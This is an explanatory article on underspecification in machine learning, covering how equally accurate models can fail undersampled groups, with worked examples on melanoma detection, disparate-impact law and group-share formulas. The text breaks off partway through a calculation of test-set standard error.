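# Underspecification in machine learning: why models tuned for defined conditions fail undersampled groups elsewhere

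## What underspecification means, and who bears the risk

Underspecification in machine learning is a gap between what developers check about a model and what people later need from it. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on other examples they set aside for testing. Many models can be equally accurate on those test examples but behave differently elsewhere. The test examples may also include very few people of a certain age, skin type or dialect, and nobody from the hospital that later buys the product. People who are underrepresented or missing in the test examples run the largest risk of errors that the developers did not catch.

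The term spread in machine learning after forty researchers, most of them at Google, circulated the preprint *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) published the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

### From training data to release

Suppose a company wants software that examines a close-up photograph of a mole and estimates the probability of melanoma, a skin cancer. Its developers start by collecting photographs, each with a label that records what the mole turned out to be. The photographs come from, say, three clinics in one country, and they reflect those clinics' patients, cameras and habits. Statisticians treat such a source as a probability distribution, $P$, and each pair of photograph $x$ and label $y$ as a draw from it.

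Next comes the model class, the family of rules from which training may pick. A neural network of a given design has millions of adjustable numbers, and each setting of those numbers gives one rule, $f$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a cost on each bad prediction. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the numbers until the average loss over the training examples is low. What the developers would really like to make small is the expected loss over the whole source, which statisticians call the risk:

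$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because it covers photographs not yet taken. The developers estimate it on a held-out test set, a share of the photographs they kept out of training. This is an *in-distribution test*, because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. If the score is good enough, the company releases the model.

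D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" to mean the full procedure for training and validating a model. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, lists the parts of a pipeline as data, preprocessing, hypothesis class (or model class), optimiser and validation protocol. Changing any of these can change which model the pipeline produces.

A good test score supports only the conclusion that the model will be about as accurate, on average, as it was in the test when given further photographs taken at the same three clinics under the same conditions. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a contract. The contract covers average accuracy, so it leaves open how the errors are distributed among patients, and it covers only the source $P$, so it doesn't apply to a fourth clinic with different patients or a different camera. Even within these limits, a score is only an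 estimate, and researchers often read too much into small differences between scores. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an analysis of medical-imaging papers in which 86% of those on classification, and 53% of those on outlining structures in images, had a greater than 5% probability of wrongly claiming to beat a rival method.

A system's *specified domain* is the population, setting and inputs for which developers designed, trained and tested it. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

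### Two senses of the word

D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many distinct models that have equally good test scores but behave differently elsewhere. If $F$ is the model class, $F^*$ is the set of models in $F$ whose risk on $P$ is within a negligible margin of the lowest the pipeline can achieve. There would be no problem if $F^*$ held a single model or if all its members behaved alike everywhere, but with large neural networks $F^*$ is usually enormous. Which member the developers get can depend on something as incidental as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, the problem often shows up in medical imaging as scores that vary from one seed to the next.

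Statisticians already knew part of this. In 2001, Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the fact that many models fit the same data equally well, and later researchers have studied it as predictive multiplicity. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) places the work of D'Amour and colleagues in that line of research. They went further by showing, with examples from medicine, vision and language, that equally good models behave differently on data from outside the test distribution. They exposed the differences with *stress tests*, which evaluate required behaviour that the in-distribution test does not cover.

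Engineers also use the word in an older, looser sense, for a task description that leaves out conditions, people or aims that matter in use. The fault then lies in the request, and the right name for it is *underspecified requirements*. For example, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests how coding agents (AI systems that do software work for a user) act when an instruction omits something important. Its 69 families of tasks involve running and maintaining software systems. The instructions vary in how clearly they convey the user's intent, the target and the possible extent of the damage, while the correct safe action stays the same. When agents acted on the wrong target, the main reason was an ambiguous description of the target. The experiment is about missing instructions, and it would make sense even if only one agent existed.

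The two problems often occur together. If nobody writes down that the melanoma software must work on dark skin, nobody tests for it, and the pipeline can't distinguish models that meet the requirement from models that don't. But either problem can occur alone. A company may state the requirement in full and then run a test with too few dark-skinned patients to check it. Or it may forget the requirement when every model in $F^*$ fails those patients in the same way, so the pipeline does determine how the software performs on them, even though it performs badly.

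### Meeting the specification and missing the requirement

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary from the software engineer Michael A. Jackson to explain how the second problem arises. *Requirements* describe what people want the world to be like once a machine is in place. *Domain assumptions* describe the world before the machine arrives. A *specification* describes what the machine must do, mostly in terms of its inputs and outputs, and a program implements it. A correct program satisfies its specification, but it also satisfies the requirements only if the engineers derived the specification properly, from assumptions that hold.

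For the melanoma software, the requirement might be that fewer people die of skin cancer without a rise in needless surgery. The specification might be a minimum accuracy on the test photographs. Using the specification to judge whether the software will meet the requirement assumes that future patients and photographs will resemble those in the test. The software can pass the test even if that assumption is false.

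Kulynych and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a predictive-policing program that distributes officers fairly among neighbourhoods. If the police already treat minorities more harshly, so that each encounter puts them at greater risk, an even distribution of officers still does them more harm. The program has met a fair specification in an unfair setting. They also put the idea in mathematical form. A provider picks the system's settings, $\theta$, to serve its own interest together with its estimate of the public benefit, $\hat{B}$. The true public benefit is $B$. If the provider chooses $\theta^*$ using the estimate, and would have chosen $\theta^\circ$ had it known the truth, the public's loss shows up as a negative value of

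$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ)$$

For a certain class of smoothly curved benefit functions, they find that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in $\hat{B}$ while the error is small, so a small omission causes only a small loss. But economists commonly compute public benefit as a sum over individuals, and a small loss in the sum can be a very large one for the few people whose needs the provider got wrong. The examples are thought experiments, so they show that a fair specification can produce an unfair result, but not how often it does.

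*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes two common mistakes in drawing up a specification, using the image of a "bounding box" that researchers draw around the system they study. The *framing trap* is drawing a box that leaves out part of the system that matters. The *portability trap* is assuming that a box drawn for one context is right for another. Both terms come from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019).

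The framing trap is easiest to see in court. Many US courts give judges a computed score for the risk that a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing. The makers of such a tool might promise that, at given score thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. That promise is based on the scores alone, but judges decide who goes free, and they follow the scores in some cases and ignore them in others. Selbst and colleagues point out that the promise may be meaningless if a judge departs from the scores more readily for one kind of defendant.

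As an example of the portability trap, Andrus and colleagues mention research that treats lending decisions and pretrial detention as the same problem. The two can look alike statistically, since both involve predicting whether a person will do what they promised, but a wrong prediction can mean a denied loan in one case and jail in the other. Selbst and colleagues add that even two court districts may differ too much for a system to move safely between them. They doubt that the usual statistical methods for adapting a model to a new setting are enough, because those methods represent a change of context only as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Some of what changes between a bank and a courtroom is not in the data, so a developer who watches only for distribution shift can miss it. Escaping the framing trap also makes a model less portable, because the more of one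 court's workings a designer builds into it, the less it will suit any other court.

### When the best-scoring model is the wrong one

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model with an excellent test score can fail in use. In an underspecified failure, $F^*$ contains a model that would do well in the new setting, but the pipeline returns a different one because the two score about equally well on the test. In a structural failure, the best model for the training data is wrong for the use. A suitable model would score worse on the test, so the pipeline does not select it.

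Their example of structural failure involves the surgical ink that doctors often use to mark the skin around a suspicious mole. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg examined how these markings affected a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The medical news service Healio (2019) reported that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores for benign moles, which increased its rate of false alarms.

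The likely explanation is that the lesions marked with ink in the training photographs tended to be ones a doctor found suspicious, and a doctor's suspicion is good evidence of melanoma. That makes ink a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in all the conditions of use. A network that responds to ink will beat one that ignores it on held-out photographs from the same clinics, and training on more photographs of the same kind would only strengthen that response. In practice, though, doctors use the software to help form the judgement that the ink records, so the ink may be absent or mean something different.

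Retraining with different random seeds is a rough way to tell the two failures apart. If every run fails in the same way, the cause is probably structural. If only some runs fail, the pipeline is underspecified. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* makes the related point that behaviour can vary between runs even after developers have dealt with bad data and structural mismatch. Developers can fix an underspecified failure by choosing another model from $F^*$, without losing test accuracy, if they have some way to recognise the right one. To fix a structural failure, they must change the data or the objective, or accept a lower score on the old test. The classification also depends on how large a difference in accuracy developers will ignore. If they treat a one-point difference as a tie, a network that ignores ink may qualify for $F^*$, which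 would make the structural failure an underspecified one.

### Groups, gaps and the law

The ink shortcut harms a particular group of patients, those with a benign mole that a doctor has marked. A *group*, or subpopulation, is any part of the population that shares an attribute, such as age, skin type, dialect or hospital. An *undersampled group* has few examples in the training or test data, either in absolute number or relative to its share of the people affected. A group can be undersampled relative to its share and still have many examples. If it makes up a tenth of the patients but only one per cent of ten million records, it has a hundred thousand records, which may be plenty to learn from.

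An invented test of 1,000 patients shows how a single score can hide a group. Two models make 53 errors each.

| | Majority (950 patients) | Smaller group (50 patients) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 errors (4.0%) | 15 errors (30.0%) | 5.3% |
| Model B | 48 errors (5.1%) | 5 errors (10.0%) | 5.3% |

The *performance gap* is the difference between groups in a stated error rate. It is 26 percentage points for model A and about 5 for model B. The *worst-group error* is the error rate of the group on which the model does worst, which is 30% for model A and 10% for model B. If both models are used in a clinic where the smaller group makes up 60% of the patients, and each group's error rate stays the same, model A's overall error rises to 19.6% and model B's to 8.0%. The models no longer tie, although the distribution shift has changed only the mix of patients. The test also measures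 the smaller group's error rate imprecisely because it includes only 50 patients from that group. An observed 15 errors out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate from about 19% to 44%.

A rule has a *disparate impact* when it leads to worse outcomes for one group without singling that group out. Researchers often measure this by performance gaps, but the term has a narrower meaning in US employment law. That meaning goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped an employer from requiring a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both put Black applicants and employees at a disadvantage. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), now sets out the steps of a claim. The complainant must show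 that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by pointing to a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

A performance gap does not amount to such a claim. The statute does not list dialect or hospital, though they may correlate with race or national origin. Hiring cases also usually depend on who gets the job, whereas a performance gap is a difference in how often the model misjudges each group's members. For example, a hiring model might select 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, where 50 in each group are qualified. In one group it picks exactly the qualified 50, and in the other it picks 30 qualified and 20 unqualified people. The selection rates are equal, but the error rates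 are 0% and 40%. The EEOC's 80% guideline flags a group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Some computer scientists have turned this guideline into a formula that they call disparate impact, but Selbst and colleagues object that it is only the first step of the legal test.

The scope of disparate-impact liability is in dispute. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. That reading would exclude most errors an underspecified pipeline produces, because nobody intends them. The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*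 (2026). Federal enforcement is still retreating, however. In July, the Education Department decided to stop treating unintentional disparities in schools as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

Harm to an undersampled group usually builds up gradually. Training aims at a low average error, and a model can lower the average by serving the majority better and a small group worse. Many models that treat that group differently can then pass the same test, and which one the developers get is a matter of chance. Some of these models rely on shortcuts that fail for people who don't fit the usual pattern. Training a model to withstand noise or tampering can widen the gap between groups further. Developers who check for gaps compare the groups they have thought to name, but the worst errors may fall on people who share a trait nobody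 recorded. Even a model that treats the known groups equally at one site may not do so at the next. The system is then running outside its specified domain, and unless someone has tested it for those conditions or restricted where it may run, the people harmed by its errors will be the first to discover them.

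## How optimising average accuracy sacrifices small groups

In the invented test of 1,000 patients, models A and B made the same number of errors, so their scores tied. A model can also have higher average accuracy than another while being less accurate for the smaller group, because the average weights each group by its size.

Suppose a population consists of groups that don't overlap, and group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of it. Let $R_g(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ on members of that group. The risk for the whole population is then

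$$R(f)=\sum_g \gamma_g\,R_g(f)$$

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) studies how the make-up of training data affects accuracy. It starts from a formula that weights each group's error by the group's share of the data, so a large error in a small group adds little to the average. Take a group that makes up 5% of the data and has a 30% error rate, while everyone else has 2%. The average error is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%. If an adjustment during training raises the small group's error to 40% and lowers everyone else's to 1%, the average falls to 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%.

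| | Small group's error | Everyone else's error | Average if the small group is 5% | Average if the small group is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 2% | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| After | 40% | 1% | 2.95% | 24.4% |

The adjustment lowers the average error on the original data, so by that measure the new model is better. With a 95:5 split, a one-point gain for the majority outweighs any loss under 19 points for the small group. This adjustment raises the small group's error by ten points and lowers everyone else's by one, so it lowers the average error wherever the small group's share is below one in eleven and raises it wherever the share is larger. Where the small group makes up 60% of users, the average error rises from 18.8% to 24.4%.

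### When the mix of people changes

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, give the general rule behind the last column. They consider a change in which the groups' proportions move while the data within each group keep the same distribution. Let $\pi^{\text{tr}}$ and $\pi^{\text{te}}$ be the lists of group shares in training and in use. For a fixed model, the average risk changes by

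$$R^{\text{te}}-R^{\text{tr}} = d_{\text{TV}}(\pi^{\text{te}},\pi^{\text{tr}})\,\times\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\times\,A$$

The first factor is the size of the shift, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. The second is the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served groups. The last, $A$, lies between −1 and 1 and gives the direction of the shift. It is positive when the shift is towards groups with higher error and negative when it is towards groups with lower error. With only two groups, any shift makes $A$ either 1 or −1, but with many groups it can be near zero, for instance when the shift is between groups with similar error rates.

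In the example, the small group's share rises from 5% to 60%, a shift of 0.55. Before the adjustment, the range between the groups' error rates is 28 points, so the shift adds 0.55 × 28 = 15.4 points and average error rises from 3.4% to 18.8%. After the adjustment, the range is 39 points, so the same shift adds 0.55 × 39 = 21.45 points and average error rises from 2.95% to 24.4%. The adjustment reduced average error on the original data by less than half a point, but made the model more fragile to every later shift towards the small group.

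Developers who know each group's error rate can do this calculation before they sell to a new site. It assumes nothing about how the model learns, but it does assume that each group's error rate will stay the same, which may not be true if the new site also uses a different camera.

Kim and colleagues also consider the model $f_\rho$ that has the lowest average risk when the majority makes up a share $\rho$ of the training data. They show that as $\rho$ grows, the gap between the groups, measured as the minority's risk minus the majority's risk under $f_\rho$, never shrinks. The reason is that the best models for a lower and a higher $\rho$ must each do at least as well as the other at their own value of $\rho$. Adding those two inequalities shows that the second model's gap is at least as wide as the first's. Kim and colleagues state the result for data containing a shortcut, but this step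 does not use the shortcut, so the result holds for any two groups and any fixed model class. The gap can stay the same, for example when a single model is the best available for both groups.

TabPFN, a pretrained model for data in tables, illustrates the danger. It classifies a new case by a weighted vote among labelled examples that the user supplies. In a simulation with four groups, two majority groups together supplied 90% of those examples, while the test set drew equally on all four. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% on the worst one. For the median test case from a majority group, 97% of the voting weight fell on examples from its own group, compared with 23% for the median minority case. Predictions for minority cases therefore depended mostly on the labels of examples from other groups.

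The 31% comes from artificial data, so it doesn't show how typical systems perform. On five real datasets, TabPFN averaged 73.75% over the groups and 47.94% on the worst group. But each group combines an attribute with the true answer (for example, women who earn over $50,000), so part of the difference may arise because the rarer answer is harder to predict.

### Why a group's error is high in the first place

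The weighted average explains why training tolerates a high error in a small group, but it doesn't explain where the error comes from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

*Noise*, $N_g$, is the error that even the best predictor would make from the available features. *Bias*, $B_g$, is the extra error of the typical model that the training procedure produces. *Variance*, $V_g$, is the effect on error of training on one random sample rather than another. In yes-or-no tasks, variance subtracts from the error on cases that the typical model gets wrong, because a prediction that differs from the typical model's is then correct. Two groups can differ in any of these parts, and each part needs a different remedy.

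Having few examples mainly raises variance. Chen and colleagues predicted book review ratings from the text of the reviews, with a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Their results suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. They also used US census data to predict who earned over $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed (the false negative rate) shrank by 40%.

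More data would not have closed that gap completely. Chen and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited data and still expected a difference of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. The features probably explain men's incomes less well than women's. One method gave an estimated unavoidable error of 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, even though there was more data on men. Small groups don't always have the highest error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, while White patients made up 70.8%.

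If noise differs between two groups, a model can equalise their errors only by using more information or by predicting less accurately than the best possible model. The remedy is to measure something new about the people whom the existing features describe badly. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) separates gaps inherent in the data from gaps that the model adds. In its experiments, the inherent gaps grew sharply when the groups had different patterns of missing values, and fairness methods became much less effective.

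Features can produce unequal errors even if they are equally noisy for everyone and the data are unlimited. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show this with a straight-line predictor. Suppose the true knowledge of two-thirds of students averages 1, with a variance of 0.5, and that of the other third averages 4, with a variance of 1. An exam adds random noise with a variance of 1 to every student's result. The line that best recovers true knowledge $z$ from the exam score $x$ is

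$$\hat z = \tfrac{8}{11}x + \tfrac{6}{11}$$

Because scores are noisy, the line pulls every prediction towards the overall mean of 2, which is closer to the larger group. On average, it predicts 0.27 too high for the larger group and 0.55 too low for the smaller group, with mean squared errors of 0.64 and 0.90. Giving the predictor each student's group would remove these average over- and underpredictions, but two students with the same knowledge would then get different predictions. When Khani and Liang added noise to real data, the gaps between groups grew in two datasets whose groups had different means and variances, but not in a law-school dataset whose groups were alike.

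Wrong labels also cause errors, and small groups have fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested training methods meant to tolerate label errors. The majority group's accuracy stayed stable until about a quarter of its labels were wrong. For the minority group, which made up 30% of the data, the fairness measures worsened steadily as the researchers added errors. Systematic errors are worse than random ones. If doctors tend to miss a disease in one group, a model will learn to miss it too, and a test that uses the same doctors' labels will count those misses as correct.

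Finally, a single model may have to compromise between groups. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) compares one classifier that ignores group membership with separate classifiers for each group. Splitting brings no benefit if the same rule gives the right label in both groups, since one classifier can use that rule. The compromise reduces accuracy when the same features correspond to different labels in different groups. But when Chen and colleagues tried separate models, the error rose in every group because each model had less data to learn from.

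A compromise can also arise after training, when developers choose the score above which the software reports a disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) examined 117 models that read chest X-rays. It used AUROC to measure how well each model ranks patients. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. In data from one hospital, no model had a significant race difference in AUROC, but 107 of the 117 had a significant race difference in false alarms. In data from a second hospital, 54 had a significant race difference in false alarms. Training on more X-rays from the group with more false alarms would probably help that group little, because the models already seem to rank its members about as well as other patients.

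### What a group's own examples contribute

To predict how much extra data would help, Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for a group's error. If the training set has $n$ examples, of which $n_g$ come from group $g$, then

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\,n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

- $\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}$ is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The constant $\sigma_g^2$ sets its size and $p$ the speed at which it falls. With $p=0.5$, four times as many examples halve it.
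- $\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}$ is the part that anybody's examples can reduce.
- $\delta_g$ is the error that remains however much data the developers collect.

Rolf and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which two groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts. Data from both groups help estimate the slopes, but only a group's own data help estimate its intercept. If developers train a separate model for each group, $\tau_g$ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model class reflects that, $\sigma_g$ is zero, and it makes no difference which group the examples come from.

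The formula also gives the best mix for a training set of fixed size. To minimise the *average* error, group $g$ should have the share

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

If $\sigma_g$ is the same for everyone, a group that makes up 5% of the population should get about 12% of the training examples when $p=0.5$, and about 19% when $p=1$. This is because extra examples reduce a group's error less when it already has many. In a set of 10,000, replacing 500 majority examples with 500 from the small group doubles the small group's examples. With $p=0.5$, that cuts the first term of its error by 29% and raises the majority's by less than 3%. So developers who care only about the average still have a reason to oversample small groups, and a low average error does not justify having collected little data about them.

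Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of two groups in five datasets while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Across the middle range of mixes, the average error barely changed, but the error for each group changed considerably. This is underspecification at the data collection stage, because many training sets give about the same average error but quite different errors for each group. Reweighting the examples or training for the worst-off group helped most when one group was almost absent, but neither helped as much as starting with a good mix.

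The fitted constants varied widely. In a task that classified pictures of animals and vehicles as air or land, $p$ was 0.47 for animals, and a group's error depended almost entirely on its own examples. Doubling the animal pictures would cut the first term by 28%. For women in the census data, $p$ was 0.018, and doubling their number would cut it by about 1%. With skin lesions, other people's images improved predictions for patients under 55 but barely did so for those aged 55 or over. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the constants literally, because different values fit the data about equally well.

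The formula also leaves out the compromise between groups, because it treats $\delta_g$ as fixed and assumes that other groups' examples never do harm. Such examples did harm in one of the paper's own experiments, where 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Removing that study from the training set raised AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

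### Groups whose share makes little difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, present the strongest evidence against routine balancing. They used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. In each, they trained a model on a random subset, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on new sets of equal size. They varied a group's share of these sets from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy against its share, and repeated this for many attributes. A slope of 0.1 means that accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points as the share goes from 0% to 100%.

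The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. Some of them are below, for models in which the researchers retrained every layer and models in which they retrained only the last layer.

| Task | How the data were split | Slope, every layer | Slope, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| | White or non-White | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| | Front or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
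| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| | Source of the images | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Online comments | Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |

When every layer was retrained, random splits of the three datasets gave slopes between −0.010 and 0.008, so the slopes for sex and race in chest X-rays are indistinguishable from zero.

Alloula and colleagues then checked three common explanations for why some groups gain more than others: the group was rare in the original training data, the first model did badly on it, or one label was much more common than the other within it. None of these predicted the slopes in all the datasets. In the online comments, the first model's accuracy and the balance of labels both correlated strongly with the slopes (0.93 and −0.95), although there were only 12 groups to compare. In the skin lesions, none of the three was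 clearly related to the slopes.

Their own explanation is the *latent separation hypothesis*. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its last layer makes a decision from that list. If men and women with fluid around the lungs have similar representations, and so do men and women without it, what the last layer learns from men's X-rays also works for women's. If the two groups' representations lie far apart, the last layer needs examples from both. In the digit experiment, a model that sorts digits into odd and even doesn't need their colour, but it does need to distinguish a 3 from a 7. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy barely changed with the share of red or green digits, but it dropped sharply for digits below 5, or for those of 5 and above, as their share fell.

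The researchers measure separation by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose that, among cases with the same true label, the distance between two groups' representations is at most $\varepsilon$. Alloula and colleagues prove that for two models $\theta'$ and $\theta''$, trained on different mixes, the accuracy on group $a$ satisfies

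$$|\text{Acc}_{\theta'}(a)-\text{Acc}_{\theta''}(a)| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}_{\theta'}-\text{Acc}_{\theta''}|$$

Because each group's representations are within $\varepsilon$ of the overall distribution for that label, each model's accuracy on the group is within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy. The gap between two models' accuracies on the group can therefore exceed the gap between their overall accuracies by at most $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the models' overall accuracies differ by half a point, their accuracies on the group can differ by at most 4.5 points.

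The proof assumes that both models use the same fixed representation and differ only in what they do with it, as happens when developers retrain only the last layer. It also assumes a yes-or-no label and the same test population for both models, and it defines accuracy as the average of the accuracies on positive and on negative cases. It guarantees that the mix hardly matters when the distance is small, but doesn't show that the mix matters when the distance is large. Even random splits of the small skin-lesion dataset had a measured distance above 0.25, which allows accuracy to change by more than 50 points. The measurement is also rough, because it compares the numbers in the representation one at a time and averages the results, which can miss differences in how the numbers combine.

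The evidence for the wider hypothesis is therefore mainly empirical. Separation correlated with the slopes in all three real datasets, and it still did when the researchers retrained every layer or trained models from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. In two large pretrained radiology models, balancing the data by view or scanner type raised accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

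Alloula and colleagues also tried to establish cause by penalising separation while training a chest X-ray model. The measured distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also dropped, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model became less sensitive to the mix partly by getting worse. At distances this large, any change would satisfy the bound, so the experiment can't confirm the theorem. Alloula and colleagues call the result preliminary.

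### When more data from a group helps

The low slopes for sex in chest X-rays seem to contradict an earlier result. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* reports that models trained only on men's X-rays did consistently worse on women, and vice versa, across three network designs and two datasets. The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. In the main experiments of Alloula and colleagues, the initial model had already learned from both sexes, so a share of 0% applied only to the fine-tuning. When they trained from scratch, a group's loss responded about ten times as strongly to its share as when they retrained only the last layer. A group's first examples also help more than later ones. The slopes were on average about twice as steep between shares of 0% and 10%, and between 90% and 100%, as over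 the whole range.

A small study of prostate scans fits this pattern. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI images* tested prostate-outlining models on scans from 32 matched pairs of Black and White patients. The only significant gap in the main measure of accuracy appeared when the training data included no Black patients. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed smaller gaps.

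Adding examples can improve a group's accuracy without closing the gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias...*, varied the proportion of women in the training data for chest X-ray models. Whatever the proportion, models detected collapsed lungs better in men in one dataset and better in women in another. Something about how each dataset was assembled must also matter, because imbalance alone would always have favoured the larger group, and anatomy alone can't explain a difference that changes direction between datasets.

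Balancing training data can reduce accuracy. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* compared balanced and unbalanced training sets for two heart conditions. For coronary artery disease, balancing raised average accuracy from 85.72% to 87.65% and cut the share of sick women the models missed from 24.86% to 4.79%. For heart failure, it lowered average accuracy from 84.24% to 76%, and men's accuracy fell most. The study suggests that the signs of heart failure may conflict between the sexes, in which case a single model has to trade accuracy for one sex against accuracy for the other. The datasets were small, with only a few hundred patients in the heart-failure training sets.

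More data from a group is therefore most likely to help when the group is nearly absent from the training data, or when the model represents its cases differently from other people's cases with the same diagnosis. If the model represents them similarly, developers can collect good data from anyone. But a group that gains little from more of its own data may still be poorly served. In the experiments of Alloula and colleagues, some of the groups with the lowest accuracy hardly improved as their share of the training data rose. Such a group may need better features, corrected labels, a different threshold or a more flexible model.

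Developers can partly test this before they pay for a large dataset, by training on growing samples of a group and checking whether its error is still falling. Rolf and colleagues tried this on book reviews from two genres, using a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each to choose the mix for a larger set. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or the population's proportions did. But a pilot is a poor guide to how many more examples a group will need. When the new set was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten repetitions.

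## Why equally accurate models differ on people the test barely covers

However carefully developers assemble their training data, they usually choose which model to release by its score on a held-out test. Suppose they treat two models as tied when their risks differ by no more than $\varepsilon$. The models they can't separate from the best one then form the near-optimal set

$$F^*_\varepsilon=\{\,f\in F:\ R_P(f)\le \min_{f'\in F}R_P(f')+\varepsilon\,\}$$

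As before, $F$ is the model class and $R_P$ is the expected loss on the source $P$. Researchers also call this set of equally accurate models the Rashomon set, and they use the term *predictive multiplicity* when its members give the same person different predictions. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives the probability that a person's prediction flips from one member to another. It also notes that multiplicity can help enforce civil rights law. In a US employment case, for instance, a complainant might offer an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity as the suitable alternative.

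If two members of the near-optimal set do equally well on everyone outside group $g$, and $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the source, then the only limit on their difference within the group is

$$|R_g(f)-R_g(f')|\le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_g}$$

Two models whose overall error rates on the source data are within half a percentage point of each other can differ by 10 points on a group that makes up 5% of that data, and by 50 points on a group that makes up 1%. These differences can be larger if the model that does worse on the group does slightly better on everyone else. If the group is missing from the source data, accuracy on that data doesn't limit the difference at all.

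Developers also have to estimate the risk from a finite test. Take a test of 2,000 people, 100 of them from one group, and a model that is 90% accurate. A 10-point swing in the group's accuracy changes 10 answers, which moves the total by 0.5 points. The standard error of the total, the typical error from having tested these 2,000 people and not others, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{2000}}\approx 0.67\ \text{points}$$

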